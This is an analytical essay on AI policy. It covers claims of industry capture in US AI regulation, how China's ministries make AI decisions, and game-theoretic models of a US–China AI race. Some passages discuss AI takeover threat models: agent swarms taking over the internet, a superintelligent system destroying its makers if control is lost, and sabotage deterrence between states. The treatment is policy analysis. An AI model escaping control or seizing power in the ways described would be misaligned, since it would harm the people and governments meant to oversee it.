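Many of the people who write AI policy have worked for the companies it affects, or expect to. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance worked for an investment firm belonging to Peter Thiel, who co-founded the military software company Palantir and spent $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. In Congress, Chuck Schumer's top aide left for a policy job at Microsoft.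 Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first AI forum Schumer organized, according to Wei and colleagues.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose former staff worked on the Biden administration's chip controls. It also paid for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

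These ties are real, but they don't show which way the influence ran. A president who already dislikes regulation will hire people from firms that dislike it, and they will recommend what the president already wanted. Showing that a tie mattered would require a case where an official with a company background persuaded the president of something new. Sacks's call to Trump in May 2026 comes closest, though Trump was already largely opposed to regulation.

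### China as a sales pitch

The most specific accusation against the industry is that companies promoted the story of a race with China to win contracts and avoid rules. Transformer's earliest evidence is from 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

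In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying to win favor with the Chinese government. Military suppliers used a similar argument to ask for more spending. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. In 2025, OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, increase government purchases of AI, and relax copyright limits on training data. A senior fellow at the think tank New America called this method an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

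The evidence that the story won contracts is weaker. Transformer notes that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI a $249 million deal in 2022, in the same period as their warnings. But the warning it quotes from Scale AI's Alexandr Wang was given to a House subcommittee in 2023, so it cannot have won the 2022 deal. Earlier warnings may have helped, but the Pentagon was already looking for AI suppliers.

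Transformer acknowledges that many of the people who tell the story also seem to believe it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chip and data centre companies. His investments look like a conflict of interest, but someone who believed the essay would also invest that way. A better test of belief is whether people act on it when doing so costs them money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia, by contrast, argued that beating China required selling chips there.

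Washington would very probably have feared Chinese AI even without the companies' influence. China had published its own plan to lead the world, the two countries were in a trade war from 2018, and officials had worried about Huawei for years. The companies seem to have had more influence over which policies that fear was used to justify. Military officials worried about Chinese AI, for example, seem unlikely to have proposed changing copyright law on their own. So the best place to look for the industry's influence is in the details of race policy, where Stigler looked in the case of oil.

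### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause mass deaths or enormous damage, and to keep the ability to shut it down. The state could have sued them if they were careless and disaster followed. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

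OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic obtained amendments that weakened the bill, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it.

Whether the veto harmed the public depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody could estimate with confidence. Suppose the bill would have cost developers $50 million a year and prevented one in ten catastrophes that would each do $100 billion of damage. The bill would have been worth having if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe was above 0.5% (50 million ÷ (0.1 × 100 billion) = 0.005). Someone who put the chance at 5% would see the veto as a serious loss, while someone who put it at 0.01% would see it as sensible. These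 figures are invented and leave out any harm from slower innovation, but Carpenter and Moss ask for this kind of account, in which each number can be disputed. They also mention the repeated decisions of elected representatives as another possible measure of the public interest. That measure is no clearer here, because Californians had elected both the legislature that passed the bill and the governor who vetoed it.

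It is also uncertain how much the companies changed Newsom's mind. The bill had opponents outside the industry, including Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Some opponents, such as Fei-Fei Li, were not clearly inside or outside it. Li is a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, but Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her start-up.

Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and objected that the bill covered models by size and cost whether or not anyone used them in risky ways. OpenAI had warned that engineers would leave the state. This fits Lindblom's argument better than the race story, since the governor of a state that depends partly on AI companies would worry about losing them even without their campaign. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the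 largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If SB 1047 would have served Californians better than SB 53 does, and if the companies' campaign made the difference, this is weak capture. The campaign happened, but both conditions are plausible and unproven.

### Barring state AI laws

The companies then sought federal protection from state AI laws. In May 2025 the U.S. House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google had both asked the administration to override state AI rules, and the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. The group's chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

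On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws, although nearly every senator agreed that America was racing China and some of the richest companies in the world wanted the ban. The result seems to count against both the race and industry influence as explanations, but the margin overstates how much. Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, who then withdrew her support because she feared it would block laws protecting children and musicians. After the compromise collapsed, Cruz also voted to remove the ban. Many Republicans who voted against the ban might have accepted it a day earlier.

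The ban's wording is easier to interpret than the vote. To keep ahead of China, Congress needed only to stop states from slowing the development of advanced models. The House version also covered state laws on faked images and on software that screens job applicants, which have almost nothing to do with China, and it offered no national rule to replace them. As with the oil quotas, the policy was much broader than the security argument for it. Carpenter and Moss would add that this mismatch does not prove what the sponsors intended. A general dislike of regulation would explain it as well as company pressure would.

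The push for preemption returned within months, when Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Sacks, then still in the White House, championed the order. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC contends no president or agency can do so, and that it has contested every federal attempt since.

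On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

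A single national standard could serve the public, since fifty different rulebooks cost companies money and help few people, so the 2026 draft is harder to call capture than the 2025 ban. Neither became law. After large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. So far, the industry has achieved an executive order with uncertain legal force.

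### The September slowdown and the accord

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called on companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, because one company acting alone would not be enough. He also asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

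If the leading AI companies controlled American policy, this should have been enough. Trump refused within days, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." On 14 September, he called the danger a hoax in a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump's stated reason was the lead over China, which fits structural competition. But Amodei had proposed talking to China. A president in an assurance game would have wanted to know whether Beijing would also slow down, and Trump could not have found that out in two days.

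Two weeks later the White House did adopt a safety text, and an executive had drafted it. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped gather support. Administration officials also worked on the text. The executives agreed to it at a White House lunch on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch.

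The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of safety controls at AI labs but sets no penalties or timeline. "This is a start," Zuckerberg told reporters.

This is the clearest case in which an identifiable executive shaped national AI policy, since several people familiar with the drafting gave the same account to two news outlets. The evidence that the accord moved policy away from the public interest is weaker. Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier, so the accord did not cause that decision, and voluntary controls are probably better than none. The accord would amount to capture if it replaced stronger measures.

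That worry has a precedent. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the commission that regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only predicting how the commission would behave. The same caution applies to the accord, and a better test will be whether Congress or the task force uses the accord as a reason to do nothing more.

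### Which company is the industry?

Four of the leading AI companies took quite different positions in the three disputes:

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | Slowdown, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned in favor after amendments | Opposed the ten-year ban | Proposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Favored an override | Altman supported it |
| Google | Opposed | Favored an override | Hassabis supported it |
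| Meta | Opposed | Favored an override | Zuckerberg drafted the accord |

The industry is so divided that almost any government decision will please some company, which critics can then accuse of capturing the government. Trump refused the slowdown, so they can accuse Meta and Nvidia, but they would have accused Anthropic if he had accepted it. Since critics could claim capture either way, the claim doesn't explain the decision unless they also say what would have happened without that company.

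Companies' policy preferences also change. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that by June 2026 executives who had supported Trump to escape regulation were asking for formal rules. They had seen the government stop Anthropic's models and manage the launch of OpenAI's latest one, and they found these improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed.

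Sacks made the opposite accusation, of "regulatory capture", against the September call. He suspected that companies with an early lead wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, which is Stigler's control of entry. He added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also said that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without permission.

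Some of this is reasonable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest models, and a freeze might have preserved their lead. Compliance costs can also hurt small companies far more than large ones. A cost of $20 million would be a fifth of revenue for a start-up that earns $100 million, but a thousandth for a company that earns $20 billion.

Other evidence counts against the accusation of capture. Musk indicated agreement even though his company, xAI, was behind the leaders. The cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. The effect of a slowdown would also depend on its design, since a limit on models stronger than today's best would hold the leaders still while others caught up. The accusation also fits poorly with Trump's own objection that no industry's leaders had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them. The companies might have been hoping for rules that sounded strict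 but were not, but that is a guess about their intentions. The government did not adopt the slowdown, so the episode was at most an attempt at capture.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) generalizes Sacks's worry. Large companies have more money and more reason to influence rules than the scattered public does, so lawmakers who regulate AI in haste may end up serving the companies. Carpenter and Moss would agree that this risk exists but disagree that governments should therefore hold off on regulating. If capture is usually weak, a rule that companies have shifted somewhat in their favor can still be better than no rule, and lawmakers can design it to limit the companies' influence.

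*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an alternative to a single regulator. Government would authorize several private bodies to check that AI companies meet a higher standard of care, and companies that signed up would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Companies could choose among the bodies, so the bodies might compete by being lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this. The plan would give companies some of the relief from lawsuits that Sacks suspected them of wanting, but in return for outside checks that the September accord does not require.

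## How China makes its AI decisions

If competition between states forces AI policy, it must do so in China as well as in the United States. A Chinese government short of advanced chips should be racing as hard as it can, whoever leads it. A change of president was a useful test for the United States, but Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. The evidence therefore has to come from the government's plans, from how its ministries write rules, and from decisions in which racing conflicted with something else the government wanted.

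### What the plans aim for

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

Later plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI+ Initiative with *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The measures extend to crop breeding, housekeeping, elder care and course credit for students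 who contribute to open-source projects, but the document does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI). The draft said China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the plan still mainly emphasizes wide adoption, as the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* points out.

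China's shortage of advanced chips is probably part of the reason for this emphasis, but the emphasis came first. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that wide adoption suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data and few advanced chips. Six government departments issued opinions on finding new uses for AI as early as July 2022, three months before Biden's chip controls and four months before ChatGPT. CSET published them in English as *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2025).

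### Is China racing?

The evidence against the view that Beijing is racing to AGI goes beyond the wording of its plans. China's planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which brought their benefits through wide use. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state program to build AGI would need to do. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, which training chatbots on more chips would not provide.

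Other evidence suggests that China is also competing for AI leadership. The new Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help make China a global leader in AI, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the plan prioritizes the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare. Even the AI+ document, which also covers housekeeping, calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and for AI that helps in "maintaining and shaping national security". The South China Morning Post interpreted the document's emphasis on basic capabilities as a sign of ambitions well beyond everyday uses.

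The state also put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into the third phase of its chip fund in 2024 and set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies in January 2025.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. The American government also leaves AGI to companies, and nobody concludes from this that the United States is not racing, so China could be racing too even if its ministries write about elder care. But Chinese companies have much less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by early 2026, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Graylin estimates that American companies have committed to spend more than $800 billion a year on AI, and China's new state AI fund amounts to about 1% of that.

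There is therefore strong evidence that China competes with the United States in AI, but weak evidence that its government is sprinting towards AGI. American officials who mistake China's push to adopt AI for a sprint to AGI would underestimate the chance of Chinese restraint. In an assurance game, they might then race when holding back would have served them better.

### Who decides in Beijing

- The Communist Party's leaders, above all Xi, set priorities and can overrule anyone. In 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of subjects that needed rules.
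- The State Council issues national plans such as AI+ and prepares draft laws.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body, draws up the five-year plans and steers large investments.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after chips, telecoms and industrial uses of AI.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and had a large part in the 2017 plan.
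- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls online content and wrote the first AI rules.
- The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes the laws.

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how the government made decisions about energy. They found that authority below the top was split among ministries and provinces, many of them equal in rank. A ministry could not give orders to a province or to another ministry, so officials who wanted a project had to win over one body after another, and any of them could delay it. Top leaders had time to settle only a few disputes. Political scientists call this system "fragmented authoritarianism". The process could be slow. Sun Yat-sen proposed a dam at the Three Gorges, one of the projects in the book, in 1919, and the legislature approved one in 1992.

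The model predates Xi, who has moved much authority to party commissions that he chairs. The CAC has more weight than its rank suggests because it is also the office of one of these commissions. Even so, Xi does not decide everything. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) notes that he personally stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, but seems not to have managed the AI rules this way. State media did not credit him with directing them, though they often do so in other areas. His involvement may have grown since, as he spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

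### Delivery riders, deepfakes and Tencent

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked for the origin of each clause in two early Chinese AI regulations. The first, signed in December 2021, covers the algorithms that choose what people see online, and the second, signed in November 2022, covers AI-generated media. Sheehan found that both began with the Chinese Communist Party's worries about online content. In 2017, the party had turned against Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose the day's stories instead of leaving the choice to the party.

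Other people then added their own concerns. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them, and some died. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC had drafted a clause protecting workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers who helped with the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the clause. Nothing else in the regulation concerned workers' rights, which makes this unusually good evidence that an identifiable actor shaped it.

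The first draft also had nothing about monopolies. The final version included a clause on them, and by then the antitrust authority had become a signatory. Sheehan concludes that the authority most likely asked for the clause in return for its support, a simple case of bureaucratic bargaining.

Companies can influence Chinese AI policy without controlling it, as the case of the technology company Tencent shows. In May 2020 its research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis". State media had never used the term before, but in January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China put it in the title of its draft regulation. Tencent's report had also described many things besides face-swapping to make the technology look useful, and the regulation covered a similarly wide range, including text. The report may therefore have contributed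 to a broader rule as well as a kinder name.

Registration, the part of these regulations that has mattered most, came largely from routine government practice. The Chinese government has long kept registers of building projects, books and websites. The CAC added one for blockchains in 2019, then required companies to register their algorithms. After ChatGPT appeared, officials began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe, so the register came to work much like a licence. The US Commerce Department similarly applied an existing tool to a new problem with its export letter on Anthropic.

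Rivalry with the United States played little part in China's AI rules. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act before China wrote its own rules, but the EU was too slow. Sheehan calls being a world leader in AI regulation a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. Chuck Schumer, however, described the Chinese rules as a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI. He treated them as a move in the race, but they owed a good deal to domestic concerns about face-swapping apps and delivery riders.

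These cases may not be typical because they concern consumer products. Party leaders probably control decisions about military AI or chip supply more closely, and outsiders are far less able to trace those decisions.

### The template from 2015

The AI+ Initiative closely follows the pattern of an older program, Internet+. The premier, Li Keqiang, announced Internet+ in March 2015, and in July the State Council listed eleven fields in which officials should promote it, including farming, finance and AI, with targets for 2018 and 2025. A different premier, Li Qiang, announced AI+ in March 2024, and in 2025 the State Council listed six fields, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

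Ministries then wrote versions for their own sectors. The planning commission and the energy regulator produced *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). The version for factories, which CSET published in English as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, tells officials to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

Organizational routine explains the form of AI+ better than it explains anything in the American record. Under a new premier, the government reused its method from Internet+ for spreading a new technology through the economy. Routine does not explain why the government chose AI. According to Transformer, Beijing's most urgent reasons for AI+ are a weak economy and an aging population. A defender of structural competition could say that rivalry was the reason, but Internet+ came two years before China had a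 national AI plan, and wanting shops and farms online did not require an arms race. The Chinese government would probably have launched something very similar without an American rival.

The AI+ initiative may not be an AI race decision, because the State Council justifies it mainly by its expected benefits to China's economy and society.

### The law that did not come

China's AI rules so far are "vertical", meaning that each covers one kind of product. A "horizontal" law, such as the EU's, covers nearly all uses of AI. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a horizontal AI law for the National People's Congress. Its legislative plan for 2024 included the law again, but the plan for 2025 mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The AI+ document repeats this vague phrase without naming a law. In October 2025 the legislature instead added an article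 on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

Competition with the United States is a plausible reason for the delay. The law disappeared from the plan within months of Trump's repeal of Biden's order and DeepSeek's success, when Beijing had good reason not to burden its own companies. Beijing had also loosened AI rules before. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules for chatbots required all their output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee, and the final version that summer was much less strict. But Beijing kept the registry and its reviews of new models. If it had been very afraid of falling behind, it would probably have loosened these as well.

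The usual practice of Chinese regulators is also a reason to expect a delay. They like to issue a narrow rule quickly, see how it works and then revise it, and a single law covering all of AI would make that harder.

Bargaining could just as plausibly explain why China has no general AI law, since such a law has to settle which ministry is in charge. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led on online content, but Sheehan doubted in 2023 that it could keep the lead as attention moved to industry and research. In a fragmented system, ministries that expect to lose authority would have a strong reason to stall. Large AI companies probably also preferred no law.

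All four explanations predict the delay about equally well, so the delay gives little support to any of them. A record of which ministries objected, and when, would help a great deal in choosing between them, but none is public.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips are a better test, because they hold China back in the race. The H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips cannot yet match, and it is especially useful for training. Chinese companies clearly wanted more of them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

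Washington had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. By August each had received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland and allowed them to ship those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. In July, Chinese officials had told companies to apply for permission and state how many chips they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total could be fewer than 200,000. Companies could use the chips to train models, but officials wanted them to favor Chinese chips for running trained models.

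Beijing's limits make sense if it expects the contest to last long enough for Chinese chipmakers to make up for the missing American chips. If it expected AGI to settle the contest within a year or two, it would have emptied the warehouses in Hong Kong. But Beijing is also attending to the short term. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) think the July decision was meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

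Structural competition explains well why almost any Chinese government after 2022 would have wanted its own chips. Waltz argued that states must rely on themselves, and a country whose AI depends on a rival's chips is not doing so. Washington's reversals over the H20 had shown any Chinese leader that supplies from Nvidia might stop overnight. Beijing also worried about security, and in July 2025 the CAC had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied. As with Washington's ban on selling the newest chips, rivalry probably forced the broad aim but not the details. It does not explain why the limit was nearer 200,000 than 600,000, or why officials treated training and running models differently.

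Those details look like a compromise between officials who want to help AI companies and officials who want to help chipmakers, though a single planner with both aims might have chosen the same terms. The limits are evidence against the idea that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent captured the policy, since those companies wanted the chips and could not get enough of them. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gained from the limits, but there is no public evidence that their lobbying produced them.

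Beijing has not rejected all American chips. The same three internet companies have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500.

### Closed records and public words

Within days of the cancelled signing in May 2026, American reporters knew who had called Trump. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership has that kind of detail about the H200 limits. Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, the Financial Times and The Information. Sheehan could trace the early AI rules only because the drafts were public and some advisers talked to him, and he acknowledges that most of the drafting happened in private.

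Public plans can also understate or overstate the government's efforts. Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" in 2018, after it alarmed Washington, but they kept supporting the industries it covered. Officials who want a budget or a promotion, on the other hand, have reason to promise too much.

The absence of AGI from the AI+ document is therefore only modest evidence against a secret race to AGI. Suppose a government secretly racing to AGI would leave it out of such a document half the time, and one with no such aim would leave it out nine times in ten. Someone who began at 50% would then put the chance of a secret race at about 36% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9)). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why careful readers of the same plan can still disagree.

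Xi's remarks in Washington on 24 September 2026 need to be read with the same care. When he arrived at the White House, he called on both countries to ensure that AI development is "always under human control", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He repeated the point in his talks with Trump, and the two governments agreed during the visit to hold a dialogue on AI.

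Xi had already used almost the same words in Shanghai in July, as Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) records, and had called for AI to be "controllable" as early as 2018, so he is unlikely to have said it only to please his hosts. But the remark sets no limit on how fast China builds AI, and in China's own rules control has often meant control over what people see online. If Beijing held back a powerful model because its makers could not control it, that would be much better evidence of what Xi meant.

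## What each explanation implies for international agreement

How to stop an arms race depends on why it is happening. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this point about nuclear weapons in a 1996 article, *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* American officials mostly assumed that states want the bomb because a rival threatens them, but Sagan thought this explained only some cases. China beat India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, yet India did not test one until 1974. By then its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, was unpopular and facing a national rail strike, and the test made her more popular for a while. Sagan added that some governments want the bomb for prestige, much as they want an airline or an Olympic team.

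Each cause calls for a different remedy. A frightened state needs an ally's protection, or a treaty assuring it that its neighbors will not build a bomb either. If politicians and scientists at home are behind the program, outsiders can help their opponents, for instance by publicizing what it costs. If the motive is prestige, outsiders can help by making the bomb shameful. Sagan also noticed that the remedies can conflict. When the United States threatens to use nuclear weapons first in defense of its allies, the allies have less reason to build their own, but other governments learn that great powers still find such weapons useful.

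The same method works for AI. If the United States races because a few advisers have influence over the president, inspectors in Chinese data centres will not change its policy much.

### If competition forces the race

A government that races only out of fear needs evidence that its rival is holding back, or a smaller reward for racing, before it will hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did, so such evidence would not be enough. In the assurance game, holding back was the better choice once a country was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would do the same.

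Inspections change the scores in both games. Suppose each country has some chance of discovering that the other is racing, early enough to start racing too. After a discovery, both score 2, as they do when both race from the start. If the chance of discovery is 80%, a country that starts racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 points instead of 4. A country that holds back while its rival races averages 1.8 instead of 1. The table shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

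| Chance of discovering a racer in time | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never pays | 67% |
| 50% | never pays | 40% |
| 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections that miss half of all cheating are useless, but inspections that miss a fifth are good enough for a country with modest trust in its rival. Sanctions that took 1.5 points from a country racing alone would also help. They would lower its score to 2.5 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, but the racing would have to be detected first.

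Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real game is much more favourable to agreement than either of these. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that whoever builds it first could defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and draw three dangers of racing from it. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to beat a superpower's army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same power over their own country, which would threaten the democracy the race was meant to defend.

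They therefore score mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is the better choice when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which means p is above one in nine. With these scores, an agreement would be worth having even if inspectors missed many violations.

Most of this result comes from the 10, a value that only a government sharing Katzke and Futerman's premises would choose. Sacks doubts that superintelligence is near, Trump has called the danger a hoax, and Beijing's plans are mostly about adoption. A president who thinks superintelligence is neither close nor dangerous would see little to gain from mutual restraint. So even the remedy for structural competition depends on what particular leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman also think political will is a bigger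 obstacle than technology.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats instead of trust. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which a state that sees a rival nearing dominance sabotages the rival's project. The sabotage might begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and end with bombing the data centres. If both sides know this, neither should try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, as nuclear deterrence did in the Cold War, and suggesting ways to keep it stable, not recommending attacks.

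MAIM needs no treaty, which suits a world where states cannot trust each other. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, which would leave only missiles and make the standoff dangerously unstable. Nuclear deterrence also relies on the promise to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike beforehand, based on a guess about how close its rival is. *The Manhattan Trap* lists this willingness to strike early among the main dangers of racing. Rendall and colleagues worry especially about Taiwan, where a race would make a crisis more likely to turn into war.

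### If the cause lies at home

An agreement is more likely to last if carrying it out is somebody's ordinary job. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link, and operators at both ends have tested it every hour since 1963. The American and Chinese armed forces also had telephone lines, but nobody in Beijing had a duty to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to the Chinese defense minister.

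If routines explain AI policy, the most durable agreement would ask agencies to do something close to what they already do. The Commerce Department tests leading American models before release, and the Cyberspace Administration of China checks models before accepting a company's filing. The two could compare methods without either government having to set up anything new. The weakness of such an agreement is that routine will not lead an office that tests models for dangerous uses to start limiting how fast companies build them.

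If officials' bargaining decides policy, an agreement needs enough supporters inside each government and an occasion that makes the leader choose. The political scientist Robert Putnam called such diplomacy a "two-level game" in 1988, because negotiators have to find terms that the other country, their own colleagues and their legislature will all accept. In the United States a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president can sign an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's AI order.

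Companies that control policy can be won over or outweighed. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, stopped opposing international limits on them, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would also bind its competitors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a similar reason when he called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, saying that one company acting alone would not be enough. Nvidia, by contrast, has no substitute to sell if governments limit computing power.

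As in Sagan's cases, the remedies can conflict. Terms that the AI companies will accept may be too weak to reassure Beijing. A strong counterweight to the companies, such as a Congress willing to impose limits, would give them more reason to resist.

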